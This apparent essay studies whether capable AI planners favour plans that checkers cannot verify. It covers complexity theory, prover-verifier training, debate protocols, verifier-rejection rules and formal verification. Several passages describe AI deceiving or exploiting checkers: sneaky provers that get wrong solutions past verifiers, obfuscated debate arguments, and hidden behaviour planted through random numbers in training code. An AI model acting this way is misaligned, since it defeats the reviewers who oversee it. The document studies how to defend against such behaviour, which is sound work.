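The order in which chance and the opponent act also matters. In his blog post *The converse of smoothed analysis*, Aaronson discusses a question from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that reverses the usual order. A random collection of three-literal clauses is generated first, and the opponent then chooses which of them to keep. Allan Sly sketched a proof that deciding whether the chosen clauses are satisfiable is still NP-hard if the collection has on the order of n^(1+ε) clauses for some small ε.

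Sly divides the variables into groups. Within each group, the opponent keeps only the clauses that hold both when all the group's variables are true and when all are false. With enough random clauses, those two assignments are almost certainly the only ones that satisfy every kept clause, so the group behaves like a single variable. The opponent can then write any formula using clauses that connect different groups. The argument is a sketch, not a full proof, and commenters on the post pointed out that the resulting problem is unusual because its definition includes the random collection itself.

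A planner is in the same position if it sees which tools, routes or suppliers are available before it plans. Random gaps in its options then do little to protect the reviewer, because the planner can work around them. Only disturbances that come after the planner has committed to a plan can make a hard case easier to review.

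## Would a strong planner favour plans that are hard to check?

A planner that can find hard-to-check plans won't necessarily submit them. It might if its objective rewards getting a flawed plan past the reviewer. It might also produce one plan after another until the checker wrongly approves one. Or it might search only for cheap or fast plans, and the best of these might happen to be hard to check.

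Complexity theory can't determine whether a particular planner has a deceptive objective. If one-way functions exist, a planner with such an objective could build a plan around a flaw that no fast checker finds. The other two possibilities don't involve deception, and a reviewer can estimate how strong their effects are.

### Submitting until something passes

Suppose a checker wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. If a planner submits 1,000 independent bad plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 693 plans and 95% after about 3,000.

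Submitting plans repeatedly is harmless if the checker is sound, and CPCES relies on this when it sends its solver one candidate after another. If the checker is unsound, the danger depends on how many candidates are good. The table assumes 100,000 candidates and a checker that approves every good plan and one in every 1,000 bad plans.

| Share of candidates that are good | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are bad |
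|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. A stronger planner produces more good candidates for the same task, so the plans the checker approves are more likely to be good. But people also give stronger planners harder tasks, for which good plans are rare, and there the same checker's approval may be very weak evidence that a plan is good.

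Whether this selection favours hard plans depends on which plans the checker gets wrong. Suppose one bad plan in 100 is too hard for the checker to finish, and the reviewer approves a tenth of those after a quick look. The error rate is again one in 1,000, but every bad plan that passes is hard. If the reviewer instead rejects every plan the checker can't finish, no hard plan passes. A planner that learns from the verdicts would drift towards hard plans under the first rule and towards easy ones under the second.

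The 63% figure also assumes that the plans are independent. A thousand small variations on one bad plan will tend to pass or fail together, so a planner that submits similar plans gains less from repetition. A planner that learns from the verdicts can gain much more. If the world model leaves out a valve that sticks in cold weather, then once one bad plan passes for this reason, the planner can find many similar ones that will pass too.

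Reviewers can guard against bad plans that pass by luck with a modest increase in testing per plan. If every bad plan fails once in a million runs, keeping the total chance of approving one at 5% over 1,000 submissions takes about 9.9 million fresh runs per submission. That is only 3.3 times as many as would be needed if there were just one submission.

### When the score ignores checkability

A planner that chooses plans by cost or speed alone has no reason to prefer ones that are hard to check. If difficulty is unrelated to the score, searching longer doesn't make the planner more likely to choose a hard plan. When 1% of the candidates are hard, the best-scoring one is hard 1% of the time, whether the planner compares ten candidates or a million.

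This changes if hard plans tend to score better. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and hard plans, still 1% of candidates, score one standard deviation better on average than the others.

| Candidates searched | Chance that the best one is hard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 14% |
| 1,000,000 | about 47% |

The best of a million candidates has an extreme score, and a small average advantage for hard-to-check plans makes them much more common at the extremes. The size of the advantage here is invented. If hard-to-check plans scored worse on average, a longer search would make them rarer among the best plans.

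There is some reason to expect hard-to-check plans to have an advantage. Plans are easy to check when their parts don't interact, but keeping parts separate usually takes more resources. If each of sixty pumps has its own repair crew and spare parts, the plan splits into sixty small checks. A cheaper plan might use one crew and one store of parts, so whether the crew reaches pump 40 in time could depend on which of the first 39 were broken. Similarly, the shorter of the sorting plans described earlier may lack the regular pattern that would make the longer one easy to prove correct.

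A score that rewards reliability could have the opposite effect, because a plan whose parts interact less has fewer ways to fail. So the direction of the effect probably varies between tasks and would have to be measured.

### Yao's case for assuming the worst

Yao argues that reviewers of very capable AI systems should always assume the worst case. Programmers do use quicksort even though it is slow on some lists, but Yao replies that a capable system searches for whatever maximises its objective rather than meeting its inputs at random. If that objective conflicts with what people want, the search tends to lead to edge cases. Greater capability makes the search more effective and failures more serious. A system might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and good average behaviour is little reassurance when a single failure could be catastrophic.

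Yao gives the example of a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions. It would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. At the same failure rate, a reviewer who approved one plan a day would approve a catastrophic one about every 2.7 million years. How strict a review has to be therefore depends on the number of decisions as well as the planner's capability.

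"Worst case" can refer to the worst initial state for a plan or to the worst plan for a checker, and Yao's argument treats them as the same. If an opponent can choose the initial state, the plan must work from every one, and a high success probability isn't enough. But this requirement doesn't make the check slow. With sixty separate pumps, 120 short simulations cover every initial state, and an opponent who decides which pumps are broken gains nothing.

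The points about edge cases and high stakes mostly support demanding a conformant plan. They don't show that the planner's search will end at a plan the checker can't handle. Whether it does depends on what the planner's objective rewards, including whether the reviewer approves plans on which the checker times out. Yao's point about deception is more relevant, because a planner that gains from getting a flawed plan approved also gains from making the flaw hard to find.

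### Is it easier to judge work than to do it?

Much of the disagreement about planners comes from a broader dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Many alignment researchers hope to delegate difficult work to AI systems and check the results. They often cite the belief that P and NP differ as evidence that checking work is easier than producing it.

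John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in 2022 that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture implies only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. His counterexample was writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

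Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible program. If he couldn't tell whether a submitted program would stop, he would send it back. He added that, in everyday experience, reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

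Wentworth answered that people mostly delegate work they can judge, so everyday experience over-represents work that is easy to check. Reviewers and fraud investigators also don't have to catch everything. In his view, checking becomes hard when a result has to hold for every possible input, and especially when someone is trying to fool the checker.

This matches the plan-checking theorems, in which approving a conformant plan means ruling out every counterexample. One commenter similarly described the search for a hidden message in a plan as closer to coNP than to NP. But Christiano's best argument was that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard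 to confirm even once they have been explained.

Wentworth thought that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, especially in fields like computer security, where a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

Another commenter pointed out that confirming each reported flaw doesn't show that no others remain. This is why conformant plans are hard to review. One simulation can confirm a counterexample, but an approval is only as reliable as the search for counterexamples behind it. In practice, the review therefore depends on whether the reviewer has help that can find flaws about as well as the planner can hide them.

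Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed with Christiano. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that evaluation is easier than generation in formal problems, sports, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. For research, he cites figures from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper typically takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, but separate committees judging the same papers still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

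That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision. A commenter in a related discussion mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before one of them found the error.

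Some of Leike's other examples support Wentworth's point about selection. Leike notes that any sport worth watching has to be easy to judge, so sports that are hard to judge don't attract audiences. He also mentions nutritional supplements, which buyers can't assess without laboratory equipment, and says such markets often fill with low-quality goods. Sellers there compete on what buyers can see, much like a planner whose score leaves out checkability.

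Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture is easier than recognising it in encrypted form. Work designed to mislead may also be much harder to evaluate. An AI system writing another system's training code could plant a hidden behaviour by controlling only the random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If the reviewer can't safely run suspicious code, rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

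### Using one AI system to check another

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike says that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate doesn't increase as AI improves. He proposes having AI assistants point out flaws that people can then confirm. In one experiment he cites, criticisms written by a language model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. For plans, the assistant would look for a counterexample.

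The assistant can fail even if it is as capable as the planner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues study this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), which concerns AI debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In the usual form, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

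A dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both know that one of them is false. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be too hard to find. A debater who claims the number is prime can therefore win if the rules require the opponent to name a factor. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such obfuscated arguments appeared in experiments in 2020 without anyone designing them.

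The new rules require the opponent to give a probability for each smaller claim, and the first debater to identify a probability that is wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw, the argument loses. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest opponent can win on average against a dishonest debater without using much more computing power.

The drawback is that the rules reject some correct arguments, namely those whose conclusion could change if the probabilities of the smaller claims changed slightly. If an argument has 1,000 essential steps, each independently 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. A case-by-case argument that a plan is conformant often has this form, because a single overlooked initial state can overturn it.

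### Solutions that people can no longer follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers, not for making its solutions easy to check. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell furthest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer's judgment matters most.

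The researchers then trained for checkability as well as correctness, in repeated rounds:

1. They trained a much smaller language model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained the large one, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the sneaky role, it earned one for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.
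3. They added the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data and started again.

By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before the training, and the prover had kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. The mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed.

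In a third experiment, the prover resembled a planner that learns from a checker's verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier. They gave it no role and did not tell it to deceive the verifier, but wrong solutions could earn the reward if they scored well. Each round ended when fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were correct. As the researchers retrained the verifier on these solutions, the prover generally took longer to exploit it. They found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions, again in a pilot study with design flaws.

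The verifier's robustness depended on its size. When its training used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, separately trained attackers could exploit it until the fourth round. With a hundredth, no attack succeeded after the initial round within the limit of 8,000 training steps. So a checker much weaker than the planner can become fairly robust, at least against the attacks tested. A verifier as large as the prover did not work well, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

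In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for the checkable prover and 80% for one trained only for correctness. To try to avoid this loss, they trained one language model to solve problems, then a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers.

| Training method | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
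|---|---|
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus a separate translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both, as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds. But Kim and Lee used small language models and didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They suggest the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

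A planner could work the same way, searching freely and then handing its plan to a translator. This would help if the plan is sound and the reviewer only lacks an explanation, but less if the plan itself is hard to check. A translator working on a maths problem can usually choose a clear solution from many correct ones, but here it would have to keep the plan that the planner chose, and there may be no short proof that this plan works.

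The experiments also did not measure computational difficulty, since a computer can check a grade-school calculation almost instantly, however badly it is written up. Researchers also use "legible" in several senses. Some ask whether a weak verifier can refute bad answers, and others whether a person can follow the reasoning. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning that looks coherent at each step may still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A reviewer could find a plan with such a gap easy to read but impossible to confirm.

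### Networks trained to be checkable

Research on checking neural networks does measure computational difficulty. The task resembles checking a conformant plan, with the network in place of the plan and its possible inputs in place of the initial states. A counterexample is an input for which the network breaks a stated requirement. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit. Confirming that none exists is therefore coNP-complete.

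A ReLU is on when its input is positive, which it then outputs unchanged, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2^300 on/off combinations to check. But many units can't switch over the range of inputs being checked. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that receives x + 1 is always on, while one that receives x − 0.5 may be on or off. If only 20 units can switch, there are at most about a million combinations. Katz and colleagues checked several requirements on 300-unit networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, even though they had proved that such checks are hard in the worst case.

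Researchers can also train networks to be easier to check. Kai Xiao and colleagues reported in 2019 that removing many of a network's connections was enough to make some impractical checks practical. Adding a training term that discouraged units from switching on or off made the checks another 4 to 13 times faster. Ordinary training has no such term, so two networks that do the same job about equally well can differ greatly in how long they take to check.

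Checkers have improved too. The program α,β-CROWN won the annual competition for neural-network verification every year from 2021 to 2025. These competitions test checkers on networks that researchers have proposed, so they don't show whether ordinary training makes networks harder to check as they become more capable.

### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether stronger planners produce plans that take more computation to check. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people could follow solutions, and published run times for conformant planners mostly reflect the time spent finding a plan. A direct test would give planners of different strengths the same world models and goals, run the same checker on all their plans, and compare checking times, adjusted for plan length. Running the test with a reviewer who approves plans when checking times out, and again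 with one who rejects them, would also show whether the planners adapt to the timeout rule.

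## What does it cost to reject every plan that cannot be checked?

A reviewer who doesn't know whether strong planners favour hard-to-check plans can still guard against such plans by rejecting every plan whose check doesn't finish in time. A planner that makes a flaw hard to find then only gets its plan rejected. But the rule also rejects some good plans that take too long to check.

### A checker with three answers

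A checker for this rule can run two searches and stop both at a deadline. One can use a SAT solver to look for a counterexample, while the other tries to prove that the plan works from every initial state. If the checker finds a counterexample, it returns "refuted" and an initial state that the reviewer can replay. If it finds a proof, it returns "approved". If it finds neither by the deadline, it returns "undecided", and the reviewer rejects the plan.

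As explained in the first section, a review that rejects every plan it can't finish checking by the deadline is sound but incomplete. A shorter deadline therefore never lets a bad plan through, but it can make the review reject more good ones.

The K1 translation, which Palacios and Geffner define, shows which good plans a fast, sound checker can reject. It keeps separate marks for each case, as in the pick-and-drop example, but each set of cases has to come from a single starting condition, such as "pump 1 works, or pump 2 works, or pump 3 works", so K1 never considers two conditions together. Palacios and Geffner prove that K1 is sound for every problem and complete for problems with a conformant width of at most 1. Most of the standard benchmark domains meet that limit, so a reviewer who trusted only K1 could still confirm every conformant plan in them, including the optimal one.

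For wider problems, K1 rejects some good plans, such as the 12-step plan from the formula-carrying world model. K1 can split into cases on x1 or on x2 but not on both at once, and neither split alone settles whether the plan works. The reviewer loses nothing by rejecting this plan, because K1 confirms the one-step plan "close", which reaches the same goal.

### Working out the price

Suppose the best plan for a task is worth 100, the best plan that the checker can approve is worth 85, and carrying out a bad plan costs 10,000. If an undecided plan has probability p of being bad, approving it is worth on average

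(1 − p) × 100 − p × 10,000 = 100 − 10,100p

Suppose the best plan cannot be checked. It is worth 100 if it is good and loses 10,000 if it is bad, while a checkable plan is worth 85. Rejecting the first plan is better whenever the chance that it is bad is above 15/10,100, or about 0.15%. In general, the threshold is the difference between the two plans' values divided by the sum of the best plan's value and the loss from a bad plan.

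| Value of the best checkable plan | Cost of a bad plan | Rejection pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.79% |
| 85 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 85 | 100 | 7.5% |
| −1,000 | 10,000 | 10.9% |

Losing most of the best plan's value raises the threshold only to 0.79%, because the harm from a bad plan dominates the calculation. Rejection stops being worthwhile when failures do little harm or when the alternative is harmful, as in the last row.

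The decision depends on the probability that an undecided plan is bad, which can be much higher than the planner's overall error rate. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, of which 10 are bad. The checker approves 900 good plans, refutes 5 bad ones and leaves 95 undecided, 5 of them bad. The error rate is 1% overall but more than 5% among the undecided plans. With the original figures, replacing all 95 with checkable plans gains 8,075, whereas approving them all loses 41,000.

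It is hard to show from experience that p is below 0.15%. By the 3/N rule, a reviewer would need a record of about 2,000 undecided plans from the same planner, all of which turned out well, and collecting that record would mean taking the risk about 2,000 times.

Running random simulations of an undecided plan is often better than rejecting it outright. About 2,000 runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the plan's failure rate is below 0.15%, and at a second per run that takes about half an hour. If the simulator is faithful and initial states arise at random in practice, rejecting every undecided plan without simulating it is wasteful. If an attacker can choose the initial state, simulation offers little protection and rejection makes more sense.

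### What sets the price

Rejecting every plan that cannot be checked does little harm if the checker can verify at least one good plan, even if it can't verify most of them. Palacios and Geffner define a problem's effective width as the smallest i for which their Ki translation can find a plan, and it can be much smaller than the conformant width. In the usual description of Sortnet, K1 finds no plan, so a reviewer who relied on it would have to reject every correct way of sorting. With the rewritten world model described earlier, even K0 was enough to find one. The harm therefore depends partly on how the reviewer describes the task.

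How much is lost by rejecting plans that can't be checked also depends on whether the planner can rewrite them so that they pass. In the online debate about whether judging work is easier than doing it, one commenter thought hard-to-check work fairly safe when reviewers know they are unsure, because a good code reviewer who can't follow a piece of code asks for an explanation or a simpler version. The commenter considered the work dangerous when reviewers feel sure but have overlooked something. A sound checker turns those dangerous cases into refusals, at least for flaws that the world model captures.

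Another commenter said that writing code can be easier than checking it because authors can stay within what they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever arrives. The rejection rule gives the reviewer some of the same advantage, because the planner has to stay within what the reviewer can check. A good planner may find a plan within that limit that is nearly as good as one outside it.

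Reviewers can also lose fewer useful plans by spending more time on checking. Palacios and Geffner's planner T0 tries K1 first and switches to a complete but potentially exponential translation only if K1 fails. A reviewer could likewise give most plans a minute and reserve a week of computing time for the few that promise the largest gains.

Competition from rivals who skip the check puts pressure on a careful organisation to skip it too. If 1% of undecided plans are bad, a rival who approves them all loses 1 point per plan on average, while a careful organisation gains 85. But the rival has an even chance of getting through 69 plans without a bad one, by which time it is 1,035 points ahead. The careful organisation would look slower to customers and investors.

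The pressure is stronger if other people bear most of the damage. A rival that pays only 1,000 of the 10,000 has a threshold of 1.4%, so at 1% it profits from skipping the check. Making it pay for all the damage, through liability or insurance, would remove that advantage.

### Software that has to pass a checker

Linux has applied a rule like this since 2014. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. A faulty program could crash the machine, so a verifier examines each one before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program, tracks the range of values each variable can take, and rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access is within bounds and that the program ends.

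A program with 40 yes-or-no branches in a row can have about a trillion paths. The verifier skips the rest of a path when it reaches a point it has already checked under conditions at least as general. Since 2019, it has also had a limit of a million checked instructions for privileged users. If it reaches the limit before it finishes, it rejects the program, even if the program is safe.

Programmers can often get a rejected program past the verifier with a small change. Suppose a program reads entry i of a 16-entry table, and the programmer knows from earlier steps that i is between 0 and 15. If the verifier has not kept that bound, it rejects the program. The programmer can then add an instruction that keeps only the last four binary digits of i. This leaves i unchanged if the programmer was right, and it lets the verifier confirm that i is in range. If the programmer was wrong, the program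 may read the wrong entry but can't read outside the table.

The burden on programmers has also fallen as the verifier has improved. Until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop, so programmers had to write out each repetition. It now accepts loops that it can follow to their end.

Safety-critical software has had similar rules for longer. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten in 2006. They ban recursion, in which a function calls itself, and require every loop to have an upper limit that a tool can prove. A loop that always stops still breaks the rules if the tool can't prove its limit. Programmers also have to clear every warning from their checking tools, and they rewrite any code that confuses a tool into giving a false one.

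Restrictions like these can make it possible to check very large programs. In 2003, an analyser called Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The analysis took about 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. Astrée did not accept programs that used recursion or requested memory while running, but flight control software has little need for either.

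Flight software is encouraging evidence that useful work can fit inside a class that is easy to check, but engineers had decades to learn how to write such software in a restricted style. A planner working on an unfamiliar task might find no useful plan in the easy class.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI faced the same choice with mathematical proofs. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents results from an internal version of its AI model Astra. The model also translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

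On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased AI model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) reports that some have no Lean proof and that OpenAI accepts that some of those could contain issues. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised about 42% of the main results, which is about 156 if each family has one main result.

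The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean is good at catching sign errors, so a rule of publishing only formalised results would probably have caught this one before publication. The rule would also have held back more than half of the main results until someone formalised them.

Publishing the rest can still be reasonable. If a wrong manuscript does as much harm as a correct one does good, and the alternative is to publish nothing, a manuscript is worth publishing when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. OpenAI withdrew only 0.4% of the manuscripts on the first day, but that is weak evidence about the final error rate, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read them. OpenAI can also easily withdraw a faulty manuscript, whereas withdrawing a maintenance plan after a pump has exploded doesn't undo the damage.

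But unchecked work also burdens people who didn't produce it. Mathematicians have to spend time finding the errors, while OpenAI's model can produce a result with about three hours of heavy computing. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted recommends that laboratories provide formalised proofs whenever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

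### When the checkable plans aren't good enough

People use a strong planner to get plans they could not have found themselves, and those may be the very plans a checker cannot handle. If cheaper plans tend to be harder to check, as the shared repair crew example suggested, the gap between the best plan and the best checkable one could widen as planners improve.

The closest thing to a measurement is the previous section's experiments on training language models to give checkable solutions, in which the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the training method. Those experiments used maths problems with short solutions, so the loss is probably larger for plans.

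A wide gap is not enough to justify abandoning the rule, as the 0.79% threshold for a checkable plan worth 20 shows. The objection is strongest when failures do fairly little harm or the planner has a long, relevant record of success. In those cases, a reviewer should relax the rule for that kind of plan.

### What an approval leaves out

An approval covers only what the world model describes. The eBPF verifier, for example, doesn't check whether a program does anything sensible. Approved programs can also call much larger kernel functions that the verifier doesn't examine. This is one reason Jinghao Jia and colleagues argued in 2023 that this approach to kernel safety was untenable. The verifier can also have bugs. In 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in how it tracked 32-bit numbers to take control of a Linux machine at the Pwn2Own hacking contest.

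The August mathematics results had Lean certificates, but Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the result is new.

The rejection rule can make this problem worse. Adding a shared latch or a common power supply makes a world model more realistic, but it also links facts that were separate, so the checker leaves more plans undecided. People who want their plans approved then have a reason to ask for a simpler world model. A reviewer should be as wary of removing facts from the world model as of approving an unchecked plan.

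### When doing nothing is dangerous

If a reviewer rejects a plan for a flooding cellar, the cellar keeps flooding. Doing nothing is a plan with no steps, so the reviewer can run it through the same checker, which will often show that it fails. If the checker can't decide whether doing nothing fails either, rejecting the planner's plan amounts to approving an unchecked plan to do nothing.

The reviewer then has to compare the risk of approving the plan with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, so it is worth −1,000 on average. As the last row of the table shows, approving the plan is better unless the plan has more than a 10.9% chance of being bad.

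The best remedy is to prepare a checked fallback before anyone needs it. In 2001, Lui Sha described a version in which a complex controller runs a machine while a simple, verified one is ready to take over. With a fallback worth 50 instead of −1,000, the threshold in the example drops from 10.9% to 0.5%, and the reviewer can be strict again. Without a fallback, the checking deadline also matters, because approval is useless after the cellar has filled.

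### Restricting the planner or its plans

Some researchers think we would have to give up much more. Yao sees three ways forward for AI systems: limit their capability until verification is feasible, accept a risk that nobody can fully verify, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction. The rejection rule falls between the first two. Developers can make the planner as capable as they can, and the reviewer limits only which plans are carried out. This is possible because the reviewer judges one plan at a time and can refuse it, whereas Yao's theorems are about verifying everything a system might do.

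Yao also argues that the acceptable error rate must shrink towards zero as systems become more capable, because they can do more damage. But the acceptable rate depends on the benefits too. If a stronger planner makes every figure in the example ten times larger, the rate stays at 0.15%. It falls only if the potential damage grows faster than the gap between the best plan and the best checkable one. That is plausible for plans that could cause irreversible harm, but less so for maintaining a few pumps.

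*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) surveys ways to confine an AI system so that checking it becomes feasible. One is to surround it with a monitor whose rules belong to a decidable fragment of logic, where a program can always settle whether a statement holds. Others are to limit how many steps ahead the system plans, to cut it off from outside networks, or to require a proof of safety before each action. Each has a drawback. For example, a system that must supply proofs can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. Rejecting every plan that cannot be checked causes the same loss.

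Gumbau Mezquita also proves a result for systems that change over time, much like Yao's theorem about fixed sets of tests. This result is a sound objection to relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to checkers such as K1 that read the plan itself.

Hasan (2026) makes the broader claim, in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, that no fixed sound verifier can certify every safe case above a certain complexity. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the case. But the theorem shows only that a verifier can't prove both that a case is safe and that its complexity exceeds a large number. The verifier might still prove that the case is safe. For example, if a vehicle must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, a program can confirm that it did from a log of any length, however random the rest of the log is.

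Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case, which is one way to reduce the number of undecided plans. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes protocols that let a single untrusted AI system convince a much weaker checker, even for some computations that depend on human judgment. One condition is that the result must not change if a small share of the human answers are wrong. A conformant plan may not meet this condition, since a wrong answer about one initial state can hide a counterexample.
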